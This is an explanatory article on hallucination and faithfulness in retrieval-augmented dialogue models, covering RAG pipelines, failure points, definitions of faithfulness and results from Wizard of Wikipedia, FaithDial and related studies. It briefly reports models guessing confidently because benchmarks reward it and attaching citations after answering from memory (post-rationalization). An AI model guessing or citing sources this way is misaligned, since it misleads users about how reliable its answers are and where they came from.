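# Confident errors and unfaithful answers in dialogue models that use retrieved or stored knowledge, and how they are measured

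## How dialogue models are given knowledge to answer from

A dialogue model is a language model that holds a conversation, such as a shop's support chatbot, a general assistant like ChatGPT or Claude, or a tool that answers questions about an uploaded contract. The facts in its replies come from stored knowledge and from sources. Stored knowledge is whatever the model can state from its training alone. A source is text given to the model with the question, whether found by a search, uploaded by a user or chosen by the designers of an experiment. Developers add sources because stored knowledge stops at the date of the training data, omits private documents and gives the reader nothing to check the answer against.

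A source influences what the model writes but does not determine it. The model can add claims that the source does not support, which makes the reply unfaithful, or repeat a false claim from the source. Readers may not be able to detect either error from the wording of the reply.

### Stored knowledge

Training a language model on a very large body of text adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model assigns high probability to text of that kind. The parameters come to store facts as a by-product. For example, after the model trains on thousands of sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, "Paris" becomes a very probable continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is in". Researchers call facts stored this way parametric knowledge.

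A model that lacks a fact can still produce a plausible answer, because the form of an answer is much easier to learn than its content. Every birthday in the training text helps the model learn how birthdays are written, but only text about a particular person supplies that person's date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

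Kalai and colleagues, who count any plausible falsehood as a hallucination, also derived a lower bound on errors like these. Their argument starts from the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this by labeling a statement valid if it assigns the statement a probability above some threshold, and invalid otherwise. They proved that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier mislabels statements, less some correction terms that are usually small. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn, so the classifier mislabels many statements about them and the model must generate many errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, for example, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

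The bound applies to a base model, which has been trained on text but has had no later training. It does not apply to a model that always replies "I don't know", and later training could make models give that reply more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that overconfident answers persist because of how benchmarks are usually scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Their analysis also covers models that can search. When a search returns nothing useful, the model still has to respond to the question with only its stored knowledge.

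### A retrieved answer, step by step

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input before the model replies. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that some headphones from the summer sale arrived on Monday, and a few turns later asks, "How long do I have to send them back?" The shop allows 30 days for full-price goods and 14 days from delivery for sale goods.

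Retrieval systems usually prepare their documents before a user asks a question. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes an indexing stage in which software splits each document into passages, or chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a database stores the chunk with its vector. Chunk size involves a trade-off, because very small chunks separate sentences from the text that explains them, and very large ones mix the relevant line with unrelated ones.

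When the question comes in, the system first has to turn the conversation into a search query, because a search engine can't match a word like "them" to what it refers to. Barnett and colleagues built a course tutor for students at Deakin University in which a language model used the earlier dialogue to rewrite requests such as "Explain this concept further". In the shop example, a good rewrite would be "return deadline for headphones bought in summer sale".

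The embedding model also converts this query into a vector, and the database compares it with the vectors of the chunks. A common score is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. The score measures closeness in meaning, which is a decent but imperfect proxy for whether a chunk contains the answer. For example, a passage on how to pack headphones for return might well score higher than the line that gives the deadline.

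Many systems therefore add a second pass. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built to resemble those in industry. In this pipeline, a separate model uses the query to reorder the candidates, and only the top few are kept. Software then pastes these chunks into the prompt, the full text that the dialogue model receives, alongside the customer's question. The dialogue model writes its reply from this prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

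### The original formula

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Write x for the input, y for the reply and z for a passage. Their model is then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

The left-hand side is the probability that the system answers x with y. The term p(z|x) is the weight that the retriever gives to passage z for this input, and the weights add up to 1. The term p(y|x, z) is the probability that the generator, which writes the answer, produces y given the input and that passage. The sum Σ_z multiplies these two terms for each passage and adds the products. Lewis and colleagues had cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, far too many to sum over, so they approximated the sum with the few highest-scoring passages (five or ten in training).

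One network encodes the passage z as a vector d(z), and another encodes the input x as a vector q(x). The passage's weight, p(z|x), is proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)), so a passage that is modestly more similar to the input than another gets a much larger weight.

Suppose the shop's retriever gives weight 0.7 to the passage on sale goods and 0.3 to a general passage on returns. The generator writes "14 days" with probability 0.9 when given the sale passage and 0.1 when given the general one. The system therefore answers "14 days" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

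The formula has no separate symbol for stored knowledge, which is in the generator's parameters and so is part of p(y|x, z). Nothing in that term forces the answer y to follow the retrieved passage z. The training didn't force this either, because Lewis and colleagues trained the system to make the right answers more probable without labelling which passage should supply them. Their results show that both stored knowledge and retrieved passages affect the answers. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They also asked it who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between late 2016 and late 2018. It got about 70% right when the Wikipedia snapshot it searched matched the year of the expected answer, but only 12% or 4% when the years didn't match, depending on the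 direction of the mismatch.

A model can draw on both retrieved and stored knowledge within a single phrase. In one variant of the model, the weights on passages can change from token to token, and Lewis and colleagues tracked these weights as the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* dominated at the word "Sun", but its lead faded over the rest of the title. The generator did not need the passage to finish the title, since it could do so when given only the words "The Sun", without retrieval.

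That generator had 400 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and most systems no longer use the weighted sum. A pipeline like that of Leung and colleagues instead passes all the chosen chunks to the generator at once, in one long prompt. How much each chunk affects the answer then depends on how the model processes that prompt, which contains irrelevant or contradictory chunks alongside the right one.

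### Assistants that run their own searches

A single retrieval fails when the right query only becomes clear after some reading. Current assistants address this by letting the model direct the search. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) describes the procedure as a short algorithm. The model writes some text. If the text contains a query, software runs it and appends the results to everything so far, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches the maximum number of rounds. The instructions to the model can be simple. For example, *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) tells the model to write short queries, open any document that looks promising, and stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

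Commercial products work similarly. Microsoft offers developers a quick mode, which sends the user's question straight to the search tool, and an "agentic" mode, in which a reasoning model manages the search. OpenAI lists three actions for its models: search the web, open a page, and find something within a page. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and comparative research can take ten or more. A companion tool, described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, retrieves the full text of a web page or PDF. Search remains optional. Claude answers directly when a request draws on what Anthropic calls "stable knowledge", such as established facts or basic science, so stored knowledge still supplies a good share of what users read.

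In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on 830 hard research questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned five excerpts. The median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33 across the models, but the median number of documents opened in full was only one to three. Models that searched more were not generally more accurate. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, searched least and answered 74.1% of the questions correctly, while gpt-oss-120b searched most and answered 38.0% correctly.

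Human annotators had marked which documents in the collection were sufficient to derive each answer, so Liu and colleagues could check whether a failed run, including one that ended without an answer, had ever found such a document. For five of the six models, the search never found one in 51.6% to 64.1% of failures. The rest of their failures came after the search had found one, as did 52.0% of failures for the sixth model, Kimi K2.6. The puzzles required long searches, so the split may well differ for ordinary customer questions, but better search alone would still leave a large part of the problem.

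### Wizard of Wikipedia

To study how a model uses its source, researchers need conversations with a recorded source for each reply. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected 22,311 such conversations in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and much later work on faithfulness uses their data.

Wizard of Wikipedia is a dataset of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. One, the apprentice, chatted as a curious learner. The other, the wizard, saw Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not see. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system used the last two messages and the opening topic to find about 61 candidate sentences. The wizard clicked on the most relevant one, or on an option marked "no sentence used" (6.2% of the time), and wrote a reply. In a conversation about lifeguards, for example, one wizard picked a sentence about lifeguard services that also carry out mountain rescues,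 and mentioned having heard of such rescues to the apprentice, who was a lifeguard. The 1,365 topics include Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Part of the test data covers 58 topics that do not appear in the training data.

A model then takes over the wizard's part. Experimenters can have it choose its own sentence or give it the one the human wizard clicked on, known as the gold knowledge. The best selection model of Dinan and colleagues picked the same sentence as the human only about a quarter of the time. Using gold knowledge removes this source of error, so the results depend only on what the model does with a suitable text.

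The wizards' instructions also matter, because Dinan and colleagues asked them to be engaging and not to parrot the text, and did not confine them to it. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, quote a wizard whose source sentence only defined surfing and who replied, "I absolutely love to surf". That reply is natural in conversation but a bad example for training a model that should keep to its source.

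### Five ways to get the refund deadline wrong

The customer has 14 days to return the sale headphones. Suppose the chatbot replies, "You have 30 days to return them." Any of five faults could produce this reply. Barnett and colleagues list seven failure points in a RAG system, and Leung and colleagues list sixteen types of error, but for a wrong fact like this one it is enough to distinguish these five.

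The collection may lack the passage needed to answer a question. If a shop never added its returns policy, the search may find only packing instructions, and the model may answer with a returns period common among retailers when it should have abstained. Leung and colleagues give a similar case, in which a user asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised no funds.

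The system may also fail to retrieve a passage that exists. For example, if the heading "Sale goods" and the line "Return these within 14 days" are in different chunks, the line may no longer match a query about a sale, and the model receives only the general 30-day rule. Leung and colleagues found this problem with a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer used "the country" instead of the name, so the retriever scored it low. Even if the search finds a passage, the second model may rank it too low to be kept when it reorders the candidates.

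A passage may be in the prompt and still not affect the reply. For example, the prompt may include "Sale goods: 14 days", but the model answers from stored knowledge or another passage instead. Barnett and colleagues saw models miss answers that were in the prompt, typically when the surrounding text contained too much noise or contradictory information.

Misreading is a different error, though it can be hard to distinguish from the reply alone. Here the passage contains both rules, but the model attaches the 30 days to the wrong kind of goods. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the retrieved judgment covered two defendants, and the model mixed up their cases and left out one defendant's sentence. A developer who suspects a misreading could edit the passage so that full-price goods get 45 days. If the reply changes to 45, the model was using the passage but misreading it. If it stays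 at 30, the number probably came from stored knowledge.

Finally, the passage may itself be wrong. The shop shortened the period for sale goods last month, but nobody updated the page, which still gives 30 days for everything. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the documents out of their classification because the pipeline does not cause them, but such faults are not unusual. Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia, like any other external source, will probably never be entirely factual, and Anthropic notes that its fetch tool may return an outdated stored copy of a page. With the outdated page in its prompt, the chatbot has retrieved the right document and reported it accurately. The customer still misses the deadline, and comparing the reply with its source would not have revealed the mistake.

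## What it means for an answer to be faithful to its source

A reply can report its source accurately and still be wrong, as the shop's outdated returns page showed. Researchers therefore call a reply correct if its claims are true, and faithful if its source supports them, whether or not the source is right. It is difficult to define what counts as support.

### Entailment and the "according to" test

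Dziri and colleagues took their definition from logic. They needed one for FaithDial, a version of Wizard of Wikipedia in which crowdworkers rewrote replies that strayed from the source. Let K_n be the set of source sentences supplied at turn n of a conversation, and u_n the reply. The reply is faithful to K_n if and only if

there is a non-empty subset Γ_n of K_n such that Γ_n ⊨ u_n

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the reply u_n must be true whenever every sentence in the subset Γ_n is true. Γ_n must contain at least one sentence from the source, so when a model receives no source, no reply counts as faithful.

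Suppose the shop's chatbot is given two sentences, one giving 14 days for returning sale goods and one giving 30 days for full-price goods. The first sentence alone entails "You can return sale goods within 14 days". A reply that compares the two periods needs both sentences. Neither sentence mentions the original box, so they don't entail "You can return sale goods within 14 days in their original box", and that one unsupported detail makes the whole reply unfaithful.

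The definition does not require K_n to be true, or even consistent. If an old page in K_n gives 30 days for sale goods and a new one gives 14, each answer is entailed by a sentence in K_n, so both are faithful.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) relies instead on a judgment that ordinary readers can make. Under its framework, attributable to identified sources (AIS), the system supplies source passages P along with its sentence s. We can attribute s to P if a typical reader would accept the statement "According to P, s".

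Sentences from a conversation often need rewriting before anyone can apply this test. In one of their examples, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The reply, "he was 25 years old", doesn't name the man or the album. In context, it means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. This fuller sentence is called an explicature, and the reader compares it with the source. If a reply is too unclear to expand, it fails without being compared.

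To run the test, Rashkin and colleagues first showed human annotators the reply without its source and asked only whether it was understandable, so that the annotators could not use the source to make sense of a vague reply. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the reply. One unsupported detail was enough for a reply to fail. In an example from the annotators' instructions, a system says the New York subway opened in "late 1904", but its source gives only the year. The reply fails even though the subway did open in October 1904.

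### Contradicted and unsupported claims

A claim is contradicted if the source implies that it is false, and unsupported if the source implies neither that it is true nor that it is false. *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with one reply about the film *X-Men 2*. The source listed Bryan Singer as the director. The reply named Patrick Stewart, which contradicts the source, and added the year 2004, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The paper calls the wrong director an intrinsic hallucination and the year an extrinsic one.

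An earlier study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), used the same two terms differently. It sorted errors in news summaries by where the material came from, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material from outside.

The two schemes can classify the same error in opposite ways. One article in the study covered the selection of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary called his rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because it misuses terms from the article. Ji and colleagues' scheme would make it extrinsic because readers can't tell from the article whether Khan had ever held the job. Another summary changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel. Maynez and colleagues count that as extrinsic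 because the name is not in the article, but Ji and colleagues' scheme would make it intrinsic because it contradicts the article. Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors are therefore hard to compare across papers.

### Faithful but false, and the reverse

A reply can have both properties, either one alone, or neither. Three of the four examples below concern the footballer Thierry Henry and come from *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), which compared chatbots with and without retrieval from Wikipedia. The fourth comes from a summary of the Goldsmith article.

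| | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Henry "was born in 1977", as on Wikipedia | Henry is "the current manager of French club Monaco", as in an outdated copy of Wikipedia |
| **Unfaithful** | The London mayoral election is in 2016, a year that the article does not give | Henry "was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams" |

Shuster and colleagues note that Henry still held the job at Monaco when they obtained their copy of Wikipedia, though he had left by the time they published the reply. Wikipedia contradicts the claim about 1931, which came from a model without retrieval.

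Authors use the word "hallucination" for different cells of this table. Maynez and colleagues mean text that the input document does not support, so for them the year 2016 is a hallucination (a "factual" one) and the Monaco claim is not. Kalai and colleagues mean any plausible falsehood, so for them the Monaco claim is a hallucination and the year 2016 is not. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, count a claim as hallucinated only if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its prompt support it. By that standard, both claims could count as supported.

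### Hard cases

Conversation contains a good deal besides plain statements of fact, and the definitions handle some of it awkwardly.

Opinions usually count as unfaithful because the source doesn't support them. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks who enlarged the palace of Versailles, and the system replies that Louis XIV "was a very good person". The source describes his building works, not his character. A strict score also penalizes harmless friendly remarks as well as invented facts. Two of Shuster and colleagues' chatbots began their replies about Henry with "I love him too!", which no encyclopedia article could entail. Dziri and colleagues made a small exception for opinions that the source supported.

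A greeting makes no claim, so there is nothing for a source to support. Dziri and colleagues classed remarks such as "That's nice" as "generic" rather than unfaithful. AIS applies only to sentences that can be expanded into full statements, and Rashkin and colleagues left interrogative sentences for later work. A study's score can therefore depend on whether it counts small talk as a failure or leaves it out.

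Read literally, "I don't know" is a claim about the speaker, which the source does not entail. Dziri and colleagues still required their bot to admit ignorance when the supplied knowledge lacked the answer, and then to continue with something the source did contain. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, define a faithful model as one that answers correctly when the context is sufficient and abstains when it is not. Under this definition, "I don't know" is unfaithful whenever the document contains the answer. Entailment alone can't give that result, because it only tests the claims a reply makes, not the ones it should have made.

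A true fact added from memory fails both the entailment definition and AIS, although people often add such facts. The journalist who summarized the Goldsmith article, for example, added the year 2016. Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge, but acknowledged that researchers disagreed on this. Their annotators judged over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations to be erroneous, so few of the models' additions qualified at the time. Recent models have more correct knowledge to add. When Zhang and colleagues removed or blurred the key information in documents, all 39 models they tested still sometimes gave the right answer, and in most model families the larger models did so more often.

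An answer that follows from its source by simple arithmetic generally counts as faithful, even if the reader has to supply some background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films, and a reply that puts the trilogy at 558 minutes. To accept the reply, a reader has to add the numbers, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions. Strict entailment would need the last two points as extra premises. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a similar problem with counting. A summary correctly refers to three fugitives, but the article never gives the number, so a checker that searched the article for "three" would wrongly reject the summary.

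A reply can copy its source almost word for word and still not answer the question. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened. The system listed the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and other bands, in almost exactly the words of its source. Annotators rated this reply attributable because they had been instructed to ignore relevance. Dziri and colleagues call such replies uncooperative, and had crowdworkers rewrite them.

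A reply can copy its source exactly and still be unfaithful, because the question affects what the copied words mean. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions with true statements about the wrong year, place or entity. For example, the question might concern California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, while the source gives the figure for 1 January 2016. A model that answers with this figure is making a claim about 2015 that the source does not support.

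### Where the claim came from

A source can support a claim without being the reason the model made it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced the model in producing it. The paper discusses contributive attribution with training data in mind, but the distinction applies equally to retrieved documents.

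In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model replies "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from stored knowledge and then attached a matching document, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reply looks the same either way. They estimated that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment failed the causal condition.

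One usage of "faithful" follows research on explaining models, where a faithful explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output. In most work on dialogue and summarization, the source only has to support the output.

How a model arrived at an answer still matters, because the source may support the answer only by coincidence. If a chatbot answers "14 days" only because that is a common returns period, its reply is faithful while the shop's policy is 14 days but may stop being faithful when the policy changes. A model can also use the source but misreport it because it misread a passage.

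### Faithfulness and obedience

Going beyond a source is clearly a fault only if the model was supposed to stay within it. Fan and colleagues object to measuring hallucination by faithfulness to a supplied text for this reason. They argue that the criterion is "tightly entangled with instruction-following ability", since it depends on whether the model can restrict itself to the text when told to. A low score might therefore reflect a failure to follow instructions more than a tendency to make things up.

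Some classifications, including *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), list deviation from instructions and inconsistency with the context as separate failures. The paper's example of inconsistency is a model that answers that the Nile rises in "the mountain ranges of Central Africa" when its context places the source in Central Africa. Mentioning the mountains is an unwarranted addition if the user wanted a report of the text, but it may be a helpful detail if the user wanted to know about the Nile.

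Wang and colleagues' results show how much an instruction can affect a model's response. They tested six models with downloadable weights and 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly without any source. They then supplied a true statement about the wrong year, place or entity. One prompt gave no guidance on using the statement, while the other told the model to answer only from text that applied to the question and to abstain if there was none.

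| Response | No guidance | Told to use only applicable text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, which the source does not support | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Wrong answer, taken from the source | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Abstention | 12.2% | 77.9% |

The models had the same stored knowledge in both conditions. A score for faithfulness to the text would have risen steeply, mostly because the models withheld right answers they had given before. Some of the improvement was real, since the share of wrong answers taken from the source fell by about half. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the source contained the right answer.

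For most topics, Fan and colleagues' benchmark still checks whether each cited work exists and backs the claim. But it lets each model choose its own sources instead of restricting it to a supplied text, which removes much of the entanglement.

Users of a document assistant, however, need obedience. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice the landlord must give. If the lease doesn't specify a period and the model answers with the one most leases use, that could easily be wrong for this tenant, who has no clause to check it against. Zhang and colleagues make obedience part of their definition. They tell every model to answer only from the supplied context, and they count a right answer from memory as an error, which they call "internal knowledge leakage". They argue that such answers are risky where accuracy matters, particularly if the stored knowledge is outdated or incorrect.

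The objection is a good reason not to treat a low faithfulness score as proof that a model invents facts, but the score still matters when choosing an assistant to read contracts.

### When the source looks wrong

Following an instruction strictly can require a model to give a false answer. Wang and colleagues also gave the models a false statement that did apply to the question, with no other source. Following the instruction to use only applicable text then meant giving the wrong answer, which the models did 69.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues still counted these answers as errors because they scored every reply against the true answer.

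*When Context Misleads* (2026) also rewards models for departing from a misleading context. In its benchmark, a model sees several worked examples that follow a made-up rule and is then asked for an answer that follows the real one. The main score is N_R / (N_R + N_C), where N_R is the number of answers that match reality and N_C is the number that match the made-up rule, so a model that always follows the examples scores zero.

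This standard makes sense when the user wants a fact and doesn't care about the document. Someone who asks who manages Monaco wants the current manager, so a model whose stored knowledge is newer than the page should probably use that knowledge. But the same kind of disagreement arises when the page is right and the stored knowledge is out of date. If a shop shortened its returns period last month, its new page may conflict with what the model learned in training, and overriding the page would be a mistake.

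A model could also report the disagreement, replying that the page names Henry as Monaco's manager but that he has since left. Many users would prefer this to either answer alone. Yet the reply fails under both AIS and Dziri and colleagues' definition, because the page supports only its first half. To give credit for such a reply, a test would have to score its claims about the page separately from its other claims.

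## How retrieval and training data change the rate of invented statements

Two experiments from the early 2020s used the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations but counted different things, which is partly why they seem to disagree about how much a source helps. In one, retrieval cut the share of replies with a factual error from 68.2% to 7.9%. In the other, a model that always received a suitable source still wrote unsupported content in 81.2% of its replies. The models' training data accounts for much of the second figure.

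### False statements with and without retrieval

Shuster and colleagues trained BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, on the dialogue dataset Wizard of Wikipedia. One version replied from stored knowledge alone, while the others searched Wikipedia first. The test conversations covered topics that the training conversations did not. Eight researchers from their own lab rated 100 replies per model, giving 180 ratings per model. They answered several questions about each reply, including whether any of it was factually incorrect.

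| Model | Passages read | Contains a factual error | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The retrieval models differ in how they combine passages. RAG-Sequence generates each candidate reply from a single passage, while RAG-Token can shift its weight between passages from word to word. FiD-RAG encodes each passage separately, then uses all of them together to generate the reply.

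In a conversation about Elvis Presley, plain BART named "Love Me Do", a Beatles song, as its favorite and dated it to 1999. FiD-RAG said it liked "Heartbreak Hotel", released in 1956.

FiD-RAG's error rate rose from 7.9% with five retrieved passages to 19.8% with 25, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. RAG-Token's smaller rise could well be chance. Shuster and colleagues note that language models often mix up facts about similar entities, and extra passages supply more entities to mix up. They also suspected that RAG-Token made more errors than RAG-Sequence because it fuses passages. But FiD-RAG fuses passages too, and with five it had the lowest error rate of all, so fusion can't be the whole explanation.

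The low error rates are surprising because, on unfamiliar topics, a typical retriever in the study placed the sentence that the human wizard had used among its top five passages only about a third of the time. The probable reason is that many different facts can work as a reply in casual conversation. A model discussing Elvis, for example, can give a true reply based on a passage that the wizard never saw. A customer asking for a returns deadline needs one particular fact, so an error rate measured on chat about hobbies and musicians may not carry over to customer service.

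### Unsupported statements in the training data

Dziri, Milton and colleagues examined the human-written replies that dialogue models learn from in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022). Two students with a background in linguistics compared each of 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia with the source sentence its writer had picked. They counted any content that the sentence didn't support as hallucination, including true statements and opinions.

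By this standard, 62.0% of the replies were wholly or partly hallucinated. Four crowdworkers, who had passed a test and a trial round, found 74.4% in a larger sample of 4,000. The students found similar rates in two other datasets of human conversations: 66.5% in CMU-DoG, which is about films, and 63.9% in TopicalChat.

Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each dataset, and the same two students rated 200 replies from each. GPT-2 is a general language model. DoHA, which builds on BART, handles the source and the conversation with separate attention mechanisms. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with added controls that favor faithful replies. All three received the sentence that the wizard had used, so poor retrieval cannot explain the results for Wizard of Wikipedia:

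| Author of the replies | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

Dziri and colleagues concluded that models amplify the hallucination in their training data. GPT-2's total hallucination rate was 19.2 points above the human rate, though their text describes this figure as the rise in "full" hallucination. Partly unsupported replies became less common, while wholly unsupported ones, the "full" category, rose by 46.3 points. For example, one GPT-2 reply ignored a definition of cinematography and claimed over 15 years of experience in photography.

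The evidence for amplification is weaker for DoHA, whose 6.5-point rise could be due to chance in samples of 200. The comparison is also imperfectly matched, because the human replies came from the training conversations while the models replied to test conversations.

### How the two results fit together

FiD-RAG's reply about "Heartbreak Hotel" would pass in one study because it contains no factual error, as the song did come out in 1956. In the other study, Dziri and colleagues would have classed the reply as partly hallucinated because it also expresses an opinion.

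Such remarks were common in the training data. About half of the hallucination in Wizard of Wikipedia (50.9%) consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which Dziri and colleagues call disclosure. Much of the rest was factual information from outside the source. They did not check whether it was true, so their 81.2% is weak evidence of how often GPT-2 stated something false. Shuster and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so a model could add an unsupported but harmless remark to nearly every reply and still have an error rate of 7.9%.

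The studies also tested different models, so they can't show how much retrieval would have reduced GPT-2's errors. Their findings are compatible, though, because retrieval can make a chatbot's factual claims much more accurate even if it still adds claims that its source doesn't support.

### Steering a model with control tokens

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues introduced CTRL in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021). They wanted a faithful model but had only Wizard of Wikipedia to train it on. In that dataset, 44% of the replies used the first person, and an automatic entailment classifier labeled only 23% as following from the source. Discarding all the unsuitable replies would have left little training data.

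The researchers labeled every reply instead of discarding any. They put three control tokens, which are special markers, in front of each training example. One recorded whether the reply used first-person words such as "I" or "my", and another recorded whether the classifier judged the reply to be entailed by the source. The third recorded whether the share of the reply's words that also appear in the source was high, medium or low. The model learned to associate each marker with a style of reply. After training, it always received the markers for no first person, high overlap and entailment.

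Human raters scored the replies from 1 to 5. With control tokens, the faithfulness of T5, another early language model, rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while its relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. Dziri and colleagues found a much larger drawback when they audited their own GPT-2 version of CTRL. They found that 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because they copied large parts of the source without adapting them to the conversation. The difference between the studies may come from the underlying model or the rating scheme, but neither study separates the two effects.

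In one example of this problem from Rashkin and colleagues, a user mentions having such poor balance that even riding a bike is hard, and the controlled model replies that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking". The control tokens also don't prevent the model from misreading its source. In another exchange, a user asks whether George Foreman invented the grill that bears his name. The source credits Michael Boehm, but the controlled model answers, "yes, he did it by michael boehm".

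On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, CTRL's hallucination rates were 67.0% and 65.2%, about the same as in the human replies.

### Why a model might exceed its training data

Dziri and colleagues proposed four causes of amplification and left all of them for later work to test.

Exposure bias may be one cause of invented statements, though none of these studies tested it. During training, a model predicts each word from the human-written words before it, but in use it continues from its own words. For example, once it has written "I've been doing", it has to complete a personal claim that the source can't support.

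Another possible cause is the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to every reference reply, including the bad ones. Dziri and colleagues later tested loss truncation, which drops the examples the model predicts least well, on the theory that many are noise. Human raters found hallucination in 55.8% of replies from ordinary T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, and in 42.5% with loss truncation. This supports the idea that noisy examples increase hallucination, but it doesn't show that they raise a model's hallucination rate above that of its training data.

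A third possibility is that a model gives the highest probability to a faithful continuation but writes another because the software samples at random among the likely ones. Shuster and colleagues found indirect evidence for this. When they replaced a search for the most probable reply with fairly free sampling, one retrieval model's word overlap with the wizard's sentence fell from 27.8 to 20.2 on a scale of 100. They did not have people check those replies for errors.

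The last proposed cause is bias the model learned from internet text before it was trained on any dialogue data. None of these experiments isolates its effect.

### Rewriting the data

The loss truncation test was part of the work on FaithDial, the corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia. Crowdworkers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies in 5,649 conversations. They replaced statements the source did not support with ones it did, using their own words because the rules forbade copying. If an edit made the user's next message incoherent, they edited that message too. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the originals.

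Training T5 on the new data, a set about a third the size of the original, cut the hallucination rate in human ratings from 55.8% to 23.2%. The replies also became more cooperative (from 2.97 to 3.63 on a four-point scale) and more engaging (from 1.72 to 2.33). The model became more faithful without the dull copying seen in CTRL, perhaps because it now had examples of replies that were both faithful and conversational.

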